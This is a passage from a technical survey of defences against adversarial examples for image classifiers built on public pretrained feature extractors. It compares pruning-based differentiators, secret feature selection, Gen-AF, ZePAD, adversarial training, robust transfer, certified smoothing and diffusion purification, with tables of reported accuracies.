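To make a differentiator, the defender removes the filters and connections that respond least to ordinary pictures of its two classes, expecting an attack to rely partly on them. Pruning lowers accuracy, so the defender alternates it with retraining. Retraining changes only the layers that are not frozen, but pruning changes the frozen layers too. Two pictures with the same features in the public extractor can therefore have different features in the pruned one, which a new head alone could not achieve.

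The classifier outputs a class only if all K − 1 differentiators that include that class vote for it, and otherwise rejects the picture. An altered picture of person A can therefore pass for person B only if the differentiator that separates A from B also votes for B.

Wu and colleagues tested the defence against Wang and colleagues' attack, using five faces and five traffic signs. The table shows their comparison of defences, apparently for the faces.

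| Defence | Clean accuracy | Targeted success | Untargeted success |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 99% | 96% | 98% |
| Random pixel deletion | 81% | 13% | 86% |
| Features moved away | 95% | 21% | 79% |
| Distilled differentiators | 98% | 1% | 4% |

On the traffic signs, the attacks on the differentiators succeeded in 2% and 10% of cases. These are the best results against feature matching in either paper, but they depend on favourable conditions. For targeted attacks, Wu and colleagues assumed that the builder knew which two classes the attacker wanted to confuse. They also had to choose the amount of pruning separately for each differentiator. When five differentiators shared one setting, their clean accuracy ranged from 50% to 97% and the attack's success rate from 0% to 80%. One that the attack never fooled had 50% accuracy, no better than guessing between two classes. If the builder uses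 attacked pictures to choose the settings, the defence may work better against the known attack than against a new one.

The method also scales badly. A classifier for 65 people would need 2,080 differentiators. Wu and colleagues report that each takes about ten minutes to train, so training them one after another would take two weeks. A genuine picture would need 64 correct votes to be accepted. If each differentiator were right 99.5% of the time and their errors were independent, the classifier would accept 98% of genuine pictures with five classes but only 73% with 65. Wu and colleagues tried to save time by having each differentiator cover three pairs of classes, but 15% of targeted attacks and 27% of untargeted attacks then succeeded.

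They discuss an attacker who knows the defence, has similar training data, and could build pruned networks to practise on. They suggest adding randomness to the pruning as a countermeasure, but did not test the attack or the countermeasure.

### Keeping the choice of features secret

A builder can also train the head on a secret random selection of the extractor's features. Chen, Tondi and colleagues (2018) proposed this for detectors of edited images in *Secure Detection of Image Manipulation by means of Random Feature Selection*. The attacker does not know which features were selected, so they attack a detector that uses all of them. Chen and colleagues prove that random selection makes the detector considerably more secure with a negligible loss of clean accuracy. In *Effectiveness of random deep feature selection for securing image manipulation detectors*, Barni, Nowroozi and colleagues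 (2019) extended the method to convolutional networks and said that the proof relies on simplifying assumptions.

Barni and colleagues took networks that detect whether someone has resized, filtered or changed the contrast of a small picture, kept their extractors and trained new heads. For each number of features, they averaged the results over 50 random selections. The attacker crafted adversarial pictures using the original network, including its old head. The table covers one network with 1,728 features. FGSM here is a multi-step version, and L-BFGS is an older attack that looks for the smallest change that fools the network.

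| Edit to detect | Features used | No attack | PGD | FGSM | L-BFGS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Resizing | All | 98.0% | 31.5% | 0.6% | 20.3% |
| Resizing | 10 | 95.0% | 68.0% | 55.7% | 62.0% |
| Median filter | All | 99.0% | 81.9% | 4.3% | 39.7% |
| Median filter | 10 | 93.2% | 80.6% | 44.5% | 67.1% |
| Contrast | All | 80.5% | 91.8% | 93.9% | 35.1% |
| Contrast | 10 | 78.0% | 88.0% | 89.1% | 78.6% |

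In three of the nine comparisons, retraining the head alone stopped most of the attack, and hiding features as well lowered accuracy slightly. In the other six, using only ten features raised accuracy under attack by 27 to 55 percentage points. Accuracy under attack can exceed clean accuracy because the attacks altered only edited pictures, while clean accuracy also counts unedited ones.

In *Resisting Deep Learning Models Against Adversarial Attack Transferability via Feature Randomization*, Nowroozi, Mohammadi and colleagues (2022) applied the method to network traffic records converted into small images. They replaced the head with a support vector machine, a classifier that fits the boundary with the widest margin between two classes. With all the features, it labelled fewer than 1% of the attacked samples correctly. Depending on the attack, it labelled 69% to 71% correctly with 400 random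 features from a shallow network, and 62% to 71% with 200 from a deeper one.

Nowroozi and colleagues call a classifier secure if it detects more than 60% of attacked samples. That is a low bar for a two-class task, where random guessing would detect half. They also test classifiers on a different selection of features from the one used in training. A working system would always use its own selection, so those results are weak evidence about real attacks.

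Neither team tested feature matching. Keeping the selection of features secret cannot stop an attack that matches them closely, because two images that agree on every feature also agree on any subset. Secrecy does help against attacks on the pretrained model's original head, but Wang and colleagues found that such attacks rarely fool a new head anyway, at least when they make only minimal changes to the image.

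### Gen-AF

Downstream-agnostic attacks such as AdvEncoder and Ban and Dong's first-layer attack need no target image. *Securely Fine-tuning Pre-trained Encoders Against Adversarial Examples* first tests older defences against these two attacks on traffic signs. Nineteen ways of degrading the input image, including blur, noise and artificial fog, still let AdvEncoder change more than 40% of predictions at the highest setting. Pruning 60% of the weights weakened the attacks only slightly and lowered clean accuracy by nearly 30%. Training only the head on adversarial images left the average attack success rate above 50%, because the extractor remained identical to the attacker's copy.

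The paper's own defence, Gen-AF, trains the whole classifier on pictures altered with PGD. This can destroy what the encoder has learned, so Gen-AF trains the encoder at a learning rate of 0.0001, one-fiftieth of the head's. In one test, raising the encoder's rate to 0.001 cut clean accuracy from 77.84% to 56.09%, and a rate of 0.01 cut it to 24.51%.

A penalty also preserves the relations between pictures. For every pair of pictures i and j, Gen-AF computes a weight wᵢⱼ from how similar their features are, and a second weight w′ᵢⱼ from their attacked versions. It then adds a multiple of

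Σᵢ Σⱼ [ wᵢⱼ ln(wᵢⱼ/w′ᵢⱼ) + (1 − wᵢⱼ) ln((1 − wᵢⱼ)/(1 − w′ᵢⱼ)) ]

to the loss. The sum is zero if the attacked pictures have the same relations to one another as the originals.

Gen-AF's second stage is meant to recover accuracy on unaltered pictures. It disturbs the weights of one layer at a time and measures how much the loss on attacked pictures can rise. It then uses unaltered pictures to retrain the 20% of layers that matter least for robustness, and freezes the rest.

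The researchers tested ten ResNet-18 encoders with budgets of 10/255. The table averages their results for the encoders pretrained on CIFAR-10.

| Task | Clean accuracy, standard training | Clean accuracy, Gen-AF | Under AdvEncoder, Gen-AF |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 93.1% | 85.5% | 74.0% |
| STL-10 | 82.4% | 78.8% | 67.4% |
| Animals | 80.0% | 91.4% | 85.6% |
| Traffic signs | 94.9% | 99.9% | 94.2% |

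Some classifiers did much worse than the averages. One Gen-AF classifier, built on an NNCLR encoder for 20 ImageNet classes, had 84.40% accuracy on clean images but only 14.20% under Ban and Dong's attack.

Lei and colleagues, who designed the competing defence ZePAD, write that Gen-AF raises robust accuracy from 35.58% to 62.28% but lowers clean accuracy from 81.99% to 68.69%. The two clean figures appear to come from different encoders. In the Gen-AF paper, 81.99% is the STL-10 accuracy before the defence of a SimCLR encoder pretrained on CIFAR-10, and 68.69% is the accuracy after the defence of one pretrained on ImageNet. Clean accuracy rose from 81.99% to 82.14% for the first encoder and from 62.81% to 68.69% for the second. Other encoders did lose clean accuracy on the same task, including BYOL, which fell from 83.23% to 60.62%.

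On the ImageNet SimCLR encoder, Gen-AF did much better than three older adversarial training methods. The best of them, TRADES, reached only 50.79% clean accuracy. The comparison does not include ordinary fine-tuning. Heavy fine-tuning alone can defeat attacks crafted on the public extractor, so it is unclear how much of Gen-AF's protection comes from adversarial training.

### ZePAD's three encoders

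ZePAD combines several networks with training on attacked pictures. Two of its encoders are public models that learned by different self-supervised methods, and the builder fine-tunes both on attacked pictures with a loss much like Gen-AF's. The builder trains a third encoder privately, using only unaltered pictures. Each encoder has its own head, and ZePAD takes a weighted average of their Softmax outputs. If mᵢ is the confidence of network i, its weight is proportional to

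cᵢ = mᵢ · exp(3(mᵢ − 0.5))

With confidences of 0.9, 0.6 and 0.6, the most confident network gets about 65% of the weight.

Lei and colleagues attacked classifiers built on eleven encoders with AdvEncoder, again at 10/255. The table shows the averages for encoders pretrained on CIFAR-10.

| Task | Clean, one encoder | Clean, ZePAD | Attacked, one encoder | Attacked, ZePAD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 93.3% | 93.6% | 22.4% | 78.3% |
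| STL-10 | 82.6% | 82.5% | 52.0% | 73.1% |
| Animals | 88.5% | 98.1% | 54.2% | 88.5% |
| Traffic signs | 79.2% | 94.5% | 17.2% | 74.9% |
| House numbers | 66.4% | 94.6% | 13.1% | 87.0% |

Clean accuracy hardly changed on the first two tasks and rose sharply on the others. The private encoder probably explains much of that rise, because it learns from the task's own images. In an ablation test on animal images, removing the encoder lowered clean accuracy from 91.66% to 84.51%, but accuracy under attack fell only from 74.71% to 72.47%.

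The same test supports using an ensemble, which Wang and colleagues suggested but did not test. Using three encoders, none of them trained on attacked pictures, raised accuracy under attack from 35.46% to 59.40%.

Lei and colleagues also want a builder to fine-tune the encoders once and reuse them for every task. Reused encoders still defend the classifier, but less well. With encoders fine-tuned on CIFAR-10, accuracy under attack was 55.0% on traffic signs and 59.5% on house numbers, compared with 74.9% and 87.0% in the table. A larger perturbation budget also weakens the defence. Raising the budget from 10/255 to 16/255 lowered average accuracy on CIFAR-10 across five of the encoders from 79.5% to 57.8%.

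### Is a network less confident about attacked pictures?

ZePAD's weighting assumes that the private network is less confident about attacked pictures than the two networks trained on such pictures. Research on Softmax only partly supports this assumption. Pearce and colleagues found that classifiers are usually less certain about ordinary unfamiliar pictures, but Hein and colleagues could raise a network's confidence on noise to 100%. The assumption is therefore more plausible for perturbations crafted on another encoder than for those designed to make the private network confident.

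Lei and colleagues offer a proof, but it has a flaw. They write the fine-tuned networks' probability for the correct class of an unaltered picture as

(1 − α) Q(y|x) + α Q_δ(y|x)

where Q and Q_δ describe unaltered and attacked pictures and α is the share of attacked pictures in training. They conclude that the second term dilutes the confidence. But the correct weights depend on how likely the picture x itself is in each group. If x would almost never occur among the attacked pictures, the second term nearly vanishes and all three networks should be equally confident. The proof also assumes that a network has learned the true probabilities, which training can ensure only for pictures like those in its training set.

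Confidence weighting raised accuracy under attack only slightly, from 75.84% with a plain average of the three networks to 77.74%. With weighting by entropy, another measure of certainty, accuracy was only 25.80%. The reason may be that the fooled networks were also the most certain, but Lei and colleagues do not investigate the cause.

Using the gap in confidence to detect attacked images gave an average accuracy of 82.5% on CIFAR-10 but only 63.9% on images of house numbers.

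An overconfident mistake can make the weighting worse than a plain average. Suppose there are ten classes, two networks each give the right one 60% and spread the rest evenly, and the private network gives a wrong one 99%. A plain average favours the right class by 40% to 36%. ZePAD gives the private network about 73% of the weight, so the wrong class wins easily.

Lei and colleagues do not report an attack designed for the complete defence. In what they call the white-box scenario, the attacker knows both public encoders but not their fine-tuned weights, the private encoder or the heads. Average accuracy on traffic signs was 80.7% in this scenario, compared with 74.9% against an attacker who knew less. AdvEncoder therefore showed no sign of benefiting from the extra knowledge, although the two tests used different combinations of encoders. A stronger grey-box attacker could use the published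 method and similar pictures to build substitutes for all three networks, then craft a perturbation that makes the substitutes misclassify images with high confidence.

### Limits on queries

A service can also limit how many pictures each user submits. This hinders black-box attacks but does little against feature matching or universal perturbations, which the attacker prepares offline.

A strict query limit can make it harder to identify the pretrained model or reconstruct the head, since both take many queries. But an attacker can spread the queries over several accounts, or skip the identification if a tutorial or model page names the pretrained model.

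Query limits are more useful when combined with a defence that stops most attacks but not all. After Wang and colleagues moved the face classifier's features away from the public ones, a targeted attack succeeded 30.87% of the time. If attempts with different photographs were independent, an intruder with five tries would succeed about 84% of the time. If the lock required a key after one failed attempt, the chance would stay at about 31%.

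## Which defences work when the attacker knows the whole classifier?

Most defences against a grey-box attacker depend on something that attacker lacks, such as the retrained weights or a private encoder. A white-box attacker has all of these and can run PGD on the whole finished classifier, including its head. The best-tested defence against this attacker is adversarial training, in which the network is trained on images altered by attacks. On RobustBench, a public leaderboard that tests defences with AutoAttack, the best adversarially trained network for CIFAR-10 had 73.71% robust accuracy at 8/255 in April 2026, while an ordinary network had 0%.

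Few developers who rely on transfer learning could train a feature extractor on adversarial examples themselves. They can download one already trained this way, but it stays robust only if they freeze most of its layers, limit how much its features change during fine-tuning, or continue training it on adversarial examples.

### Training on attacked pictures

Ordinary training looks for the weights θ that give the lowest average loss. Adversarial training looks for the weights that give the lowest average loss after the worst perturbation within the budget:

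min over θ of the average of [ max over ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε of L(x + δ, y; θ) ]

The builder's problem is the outer minimum, which depends on the attacker's inner maximum. Nobody can solve the inner problem exactly for a deep network, so the builder approximates it with a few steps of PGD on each batch of images, updates the weights on the altered images, and attacks the next batch using the new weights.

The cat example can illustrate one step if its two features again stand for pixels. FGSM with a step of 0.6 moves (2, 1) to (1.4, 1.6), where the head gives "cat" 39.6% and "dog" 48.4%. The gradient of the loss with respect to each weight row is (pᵢ − yᵢ) times the input, which for "cat" is −0.60 × (1.4, 1.6), or about (−0.85, −0.97). With a learning rate of 0.1, the builder subtracts a tenth of this gradient, which changes the "cat" row from (1, 0) to (1.08, 0.10). The same update rule changes the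 "dog" row from (0, 1) to (−0.07, 0.92). The head now labels the altered picture "cat" with 51% confidence. FGSM on the new weights produces (1.4, 1.6) again, so the attack now fails on this picture.

Adversarial training needs a strong attack. Davchev, Korres and colleagues (2019), in *An Empirical Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness under Transfer Learning*, trained a CIFAR-10 network on FGSM pictures. It had 78.6% accuracy under FGSM but 13.5% under PGD. In another version, FGSM used each picture's true label, and the network was more accurate on the attacked pictures (88.5%) than on clean ones (87.4%), but its accuracy under PGD was 0.2%. The network had probably learned to read the label from the predictable single-step perturbation.

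### What it costs

Running ten steps of PGD on every training image makes training take about ten times as much computation, according to *A Guide to Robust Generalization* (2025), a large comparison of ways to fine-tune for robustness.

Adversarial training also lowers accuracy on clean images. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) compared 186 robust models from RobustBench with ordinary networks. The last column shows how much less accurate the robust models were on clean images than ordinary networks of the same or a similar design.

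| Pictures and budget | Models | Average clean accuracy | Average robust accuracy | Clean accuracy lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 98 | 87.5% | 53.4% | 7.6 points |
| CIFAR-10, Euclidean 0.5 | 20 | 91.8% | 76.4% | 3.5 points |
| CIFAR-100, 8/255 | 38 | 66.6% | 32.1% | 17.5 points |
| ImageNet, 4/255 | 30 | 73.1% | 46.7% | 8.5 points |

For about half of the models, Bunzel had no figure for an ordinary network of exactly the same design and used the figure for a related network. Counting only the exact matches gives a loss of 14.0 points on CIFAR-100, but leaves just ten models.

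A builder with enough resources can make the loss of clean accuracy much smaller. The leading CIFAR-10 model on RobustBench has 93.68% clean accuracy, 1.1 points below the ordinary network on the same list. But it is a far larger network and was trained on an additional 300 million synthetic images.

### Moving a robust network to a new task

Davchev and colleagues trained one ResNet56 on ordinary CIFAR-100 images and another partly on images perturbed with PGD. They then adapted both to CIFAR-10 by retraining the last layer, the last block of layers or the whole network. Each table cell shows clean accuracy followed by accuracy under white-box PGD at about 8/255.

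| Starting network | Layers retrained | Retrained on clean pictures | Retrained on clean and attacked pictures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | Last layer | 73.1% / 0.0% | 52.2% / 0.0% |
| Ordinary | Last block | 91.2% / 0.0% | 60.8% / 1.0% |
| Ordinary | All | 92.6% / 0.0% | 81.5% / 39.2% |
| Robust | Last layer | 64.9% / 12.0% | 61.3% / 20.3% |
| Robust | Last block | 84.6% / 12.5% | 81.3% / 39.1% |
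| Robust | All | 91.4% / 0.0% | 82.6% / 41.3% |

A robust network keeps some robustness if the builder retrains only its last layers on clean images, but loses all of it if the builder fine-tunes the whole network on them. Adversarially training only the head adds no robustness when the extractor is an ordinary one.

The paper's abstract reports that transfer adds 5.2 points, the difference between the 41.3% in the last row and the 36.1% of a network trained from random weights on attacked CIFAR-10 images. Starting from an ordinary network already gave 39.2%, so starting from a robust one added only 2.1 of the 5.2 points.

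Shafahi, Saadatpanah and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarially robust transfer learning*, studied frozen extractors with larger networks. They trained each new head only on clean images and tested it with 20 steps of PGD. The attack budget was 8/255 for the CIFAR-100 extractors and 5/255 for the ImageNet ones.

| Extractor | New task | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100, ordinary | CIFAR-10 | 83.05% | 0.00% |
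| CIFAR-100, robust | CIFAR-10 | 72.05% | 17.70% |
| ImageNet, ordinary | CIFAR-10 | 90.49% | 0.01% |
| ImageNet, robust | CIFAR-10 | 88.33% | 22.66% |
| ImageNet, ordinary | CIFAR-100 | 72.84% | 0.05% |
| ImageNet, robust | CIFAR-100 | 68.88% | 15.21% |

Robustness lowered clean accuracy by only two to four points when the classifier used the ImageNet extractor. But a network of the same design trained from scratch on adversarial CIFAR-10 images had 53.11% robust accuracy, more than twice that of the transferred network.

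In an experiment by Shafahi and colleagues, robustness transferred better between similar tasks. They trained a robust extractor on half of the CIFAR-100 classes. Robust accuracy was 25.16% with a new head for the same classes and 15.86% with a head for the other half.

### Why an ordinary head can stay robust

The margin bound explains how a head trained without attacked pictures can still resist attacks. In the earlier two-class example, the attacker needed to shift the features by 1.41 to reach a tie. If no perturbation within the budget could shift them by more than 1, the picture would be safe even from an attacker who knew every weight.

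Adversarial training penalises only those shifts that raise the loss of the old head, so it does not directly limit the size of the shift. A new head may rely on features that the old one ignored. The features may also be much less stable on unfamiliar pictures, as Nern and colleagues found.

Studies disagree on whether a robust network stays robust when it is given a new head. When Shafahi and colleagues retrained only the last layer of a robust network on clean images from its original task, robustness did not fall. *On the Properties of Adversarially-Trained CNNs* (2022) reports that the same procedure can raise clean accuracy noticeably but lowers robust accuracy by more. It attributes the differences to the combinations of features that the head selects, which fits the margin bound.

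A more direct approach is to train the extractor to keep its features stable. *Transferable Adversarial Robustness for Speech Foundation Models via Hierarchical Stabilization* (2026) describes FARE, which does this for CLIP's image encoder so that systems already built on CLIP can use the robust version without retraining.

Extra layers in the head can make a classifier seem more robust than it is. Shafahi and colleagues put heads with up to five hidden layers on an ordinary ImageNet extractor, and accuracy under PGD rose from 0.00% to 6.61%. Suspecting that Softmax had saturated, they switched to Carlini and Wagner's loss, and accuracy fell back to 0.00%. The robust extractor stayed robust under the same loss.

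### Fine-tuning without losing robustness

Freezing the extractor preserves robustness but limits clean accuracy. To get more of both, Shafahi and colleagues fine-tuned the robust CIFAR-100 network on clean CIFAR-10 pictures while minimising

cross-entropy + λ · ‖f(x) − f₀(x)‖

where f₀ is the original robust extractor. A larger λ holds the features closer to the original ones.

| λ | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
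|---|---|---|
| 0.0000001 | 89.07% | 0.61% |
| 0.001 | 86.15% | 4.70% |
| 0.005 | 79.35% | 17.61% |
| 0.1 | 73.39% | 18.62% |
| Extractor frozen | 72.05% | 17.70% |

At λ = 0.005, the network was about as robust as with a frozen extractor, and its clean accuracy was seven points higher. Chin and colleagues had found that a similar penalty made classifiers easier to fool with images crafted on the public model. The penalty keeps a classifier close to the public model, so it preserved the weaknesses of their ordinary model, but it preserves robustness when the public model is robust.

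Whether a builder should also train on attacked pictures depends on how much data they have. Shafahi and colleagues compared the options on small subsets of CIFAR-100. With very few pictures per class, freezing a robust extractor and training the head on clean pictures gave the best clean and robust accuracy. With more data, fine-tuning on attacked pictures gave higher robust accuracy, but it took three times as long and still gave lower clean accuracy.

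### The starting weights in adversarial fine-tuning

Adversarial fine-tuning applies the min–max problem only to the weights the builder retrains. In *Initialization Matters for Adversarial Transfer Learning*, Hua, Gu and colleagues (2023) tested it on two vision transformers, starting from either ordinary or robust ImageNet weights. They compared full fine-tuning, training only the head, and four methods, including LoRA, that train a small share of the weights.

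Starting from robust weights gave higher robust accuracy with every method. With ordinary starting weights, adversarial training of the head alone left robust accuracy below 5%, and no method that trains few weights reached 20% on Caltech-256. A better decision boundary does not help much if an attack can push the extractor's features across almost any boundary. CLIP was trained on far more images than the ordinary ImageNet model, but it was no better as a starting point.

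With robust weights, training only the head on attacked pictures gave the highest robust accuracy on Caltech-256, although this method needs the least computation. For one of the transformers, 87% of that robustness was already there when the researchers trained the head on clean pictures, and training on attacked ones added only the remaining 13%.

A builder can use results from ordinary training to predict when adversarially training only the head will suffice. If head-only training is about as accurate as full fine-tuning on clean images after ordinary training, it will probably also be about as robust after adversarial training. Hua and colleagues found a correlation of 0.896 between these two comparisons over 51 models.

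Robust linear initialisation (RoLI) has two stages. The builder first freezes the robust extractor and trains the head on attacked pictures, then starts adversarial fine-tuning from this head instead of a random one. The table shows one transformer's accuracy on clean pictures and under ten steps of PGD at 8/255.

| Trained on attacked pictures | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | Caltech-256 | Birds | Dogs |
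|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Head only | 84.2% / 37.3% | 67.7% / 25.5% | 81.8% / 54.5% | 69.9% / 24.6% | 91.6% / 45.5% |
| Everything, random head | 93.0% / 59.1% | 74.4% / 35.6% | 77.4% / 49.1% | 70.8% / 31.6% | 65.9% / 24.8% |
| Everything, RoLI | 94.2% / 60.9% | 76.3% / 37.4% | 83.8% / 55.4% | 74.3% / 32.0% | 91.6% / 45.6% |

With full fine-tuning, RoLI raised average robust accuracy by 6.2 points, but two-thirds of that gain came from the dog dataset. On that dataset, the second stage barely improved on training the head alone. RoLI did better there because it avoided the damage that full fine-tuning causes when it starts with a random head. Averaged over full fine-tuning and three methods that need less computation, RoLI raised clean accuracy by 3.88 points and robust accuracy by 2.44. (One caption in the paper swaps these two numbers.) On the bird dataset, it lowered robust accuracy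 for all three of those methods.

Inherited robustness also depends on the budget used in pretraining. The extractor was pretrained against perturbations of 4/255. With only the head retrained, the dog classifier had 73.5% accuracy under AutoAttack at 4/255 and 30.9% at 8/255. Combining RoLI with LoRA gave 74.3% and 38.4%, so training more weights at the larger budget helped mainly against the 8/255 attack.

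RoLI requires two rounds of adversarial training, but a faster attack may be enough for both. *Are Fast Methods Stable in Adversarially Robust Transfer Learning?* (2025) reports that replacing PGD with FGSM lowered robust accuracy by 0.08 points at 4/255 and 1.22 points at 8/255, while PGD took 4.2 times as long. FGSM training failed badly for Davchev and colleagues, but their networks had never trained against PGD, so FGSM training may need robust starting weights to work.

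### Which pretrained model to start from

*A Guide to Robust Generalization* tests these choices more widely. It covers 40 pretrained models and six datasets with about 1,000 to 7,000 training pictures each. The researchers trained every classifier at 4/255, using either standard adversarial training or TRADES, which minimises

cross-entropy on the clean picture + β · KL( p(x) ‖ p(x′) )

The second term, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how much the attack changes the Softmax outputs. Accuracy was then averaged over clean images, three kinds of adversarial perturbation, and common faults such as blur and snow.

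The best classifier after 50 passes of full fine-tuning averaged about 66%, compared with about 41% for the best after five passes and about 43% for the best with only the head trained. TRADES did better than standard adversarial training overall.

Models with robust pretraining took the first three places in both settings that used less compute, but after 50 passes the best of them ranked ninth out of 80 combinations of model and loss. A ConvNeXt, a modern convolutional network, ranked first with ordinary pretraining on a larger version of ImageNet. At least for builders who can run long adversarial fine-tuning, this result qualifies Hua and colleagues' conclusion that robust pretraining is necessary. But only five of the 40 models had robust pretraining, all on the smaller ImageNet, so the comparison cannot separate the effect of the type of pretraining from that of the amount of data.

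### Convolutional networks and transformers

Convolutional networks gave the best result on all six datasets in *A Guide to Robust Generalization*. The paper tested models with at most about 90 million weights and suggests that transformers may do better at larger sizes.

*Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (Reznik, Sipper and colleagues, 2026) lists four robust ImageNet classifiers, each tested with AutoAttack at 4/255 on the same 1,000 images.

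| Network | Type | Weights (millions) | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-101 | Convolutional | 44.5 | 71.0% | 42.2% |
| ViT-B/16 | Transformer | 86.6 | 74.7% | 49.7% |
| ConvNeXt-L | Convolutional | 197.8 | 78.8% | 60.1% |
| Swin-L | Transformer | 196.5 | 79.7% | 62.3% |

The two largest networks are almost the same size, and with 1,000 pictures the 2.2-point difference between them could be due to chance. Size and training method seem to matter more here than the type of network. Singh, Croce and Hein (2023), in *Revisiting Adversarial Training for ImageNet*, found that small changes to either type, such as replacing the first layer with several convolutions, significantly affected robustness. Their modified ConvNeXt was the most robust to the kind of perturbation used in training, while their modified vision transformer was the most robust to other kinds.

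Convolutional networks have a larger lead over transformers on the CIFAR-10 leaderboard, but that lead is weak evidence about architecture because the training data seems to differ. The best transformer listed on RobustBench has 57.58% robust accuracy, 16 points below the leader. The leader was trained with 300 million synthetic images, while the transformer's entry lists none.

### How much robustness the best models have

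Mądry and colleagues' network has 44.04% robust accuracy on RobustBench, so the record for CIFAR-10 has risen by almost 30 points since 2017. On CIFAR-100, which is much harder, the best model has 75.22% clean accuracy and 42.66% robust accuracy at 8/255, according to the model tables that RobustBench's maintainers publish on PyPI. These networks were trained at great expense for one task, so most builders of downstream classifiers should expect lower accuracy.

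Adaptive attacks have lowered some of the figures. The MeanSparse model first scored 75.28% on CIFAR-10, which would put it in the lead, but an attack adapted to it lowered this to 73.10%. Another model's score fell from 71.28% to 64.20%.

All these results apply to one kind of perturbation at one budget. *Auto-ART* cites a benchmark that tested 16 robust models with nine attacks at 20 strengths. In the worst case, the models did worse than random guessing.

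Robust networks can also disagree with people about what a picture shows. Reznik and colleagues generated 1,008 pictures, each of which made two of four robust classifiers give different answers, and asked 60 people to choose between the two labels. The four classifiers matched individual people's choices 48.6% to 51.3% of the time. Each person had to side with one classifier in the pair, so the pair's average match rate had to be 50%. A fairer test used 17 other robust models that had played no part in making the pictures. They agreed with people 67.3% of the time, while people agreed with one another 81.3% of the time. A small perturbation budget therefore covers only some of the pictures that a robust classifier can get wrong.

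### Certified defences

A certified defence proves that no perturbation of a given image, up to a stated size, can change the classifier's prediction, even if the attacker knows every weight. Adversarial training gives no such guarantee, so a stronger attack may still succeed.

The best-known method is randomised smoothing, which *Auto-ART* credits to Cohen and colleagues. The classifier labels many copies of a picture, each with different random noise of standard deviation σ, and gives the majority answer. If that answer gets a share p of the votes, no perturbation with a Euclidean length below

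R = σ · Φ⁻¹(p)

can change it. Here Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the normal distribution's cumulative function. The classifier estimates p from a finite number of copies, so the guarantee holds with high probability rather than certainty.

With σ = 0.25 and p = 90%, R is 0.32. Changing every value in a CIFAR-10 picture by 8/255 produces a perturbation with a Euclidean length of 1.74, more than five times R. A useful Euclidean guarantee can therefore fall far short of covering the usual pixel budget of 8/255.

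Other methods directly certify robustness within the pixel budget, but they greatly reduce clean accuracy. One small network on RobustBench, published in 2020, has a proven robust accuracy of 32.24% at 8/255. Its accuracy under AutoAttack is 32.64%, so the proven bound is close to the true robust accuracy. Its clean accuracy is only 44.73%.

### Cleaning the picture first

Input purification is meant to remove the perturbation before the picture reaches the classifier. A common version adds noise to the input to drown out the perturbation, then removes the noise step by step using a diffusion model, a generator trained to turn noise into realistic pictures. This could suit a builder with a frozen extractor because it requires no retraining, but purification alone doesn't guarantee robustness.

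The random noise and the many steps also make the defence hard to test. The maintainers of RobustBench warn that defences with randomness or an optimisation loop often obstruct gradient attacks without adding much real robustness, unless they come with a proof. An attacker who knows the purifier can include it in the attack and average the gradient over many random draws, so that the perturbation works regardless of the noise.

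Yagoda and colleagues trained a head on the frozen features of a diffusion model and added random noise to each image at test time. One version had a reported robust accuracy of 46.0% under AutoAttack. *Expanding the Role of Diffusion Models for Robust Classifier Training* (2026) reports that a simple attack that averages over the noise reduces this to 17.3%. The paper also reports a test of a single-layer head on another diffusion model with the noise held fixed, and concludes that diffusion features still need adversarial training to be competitive.
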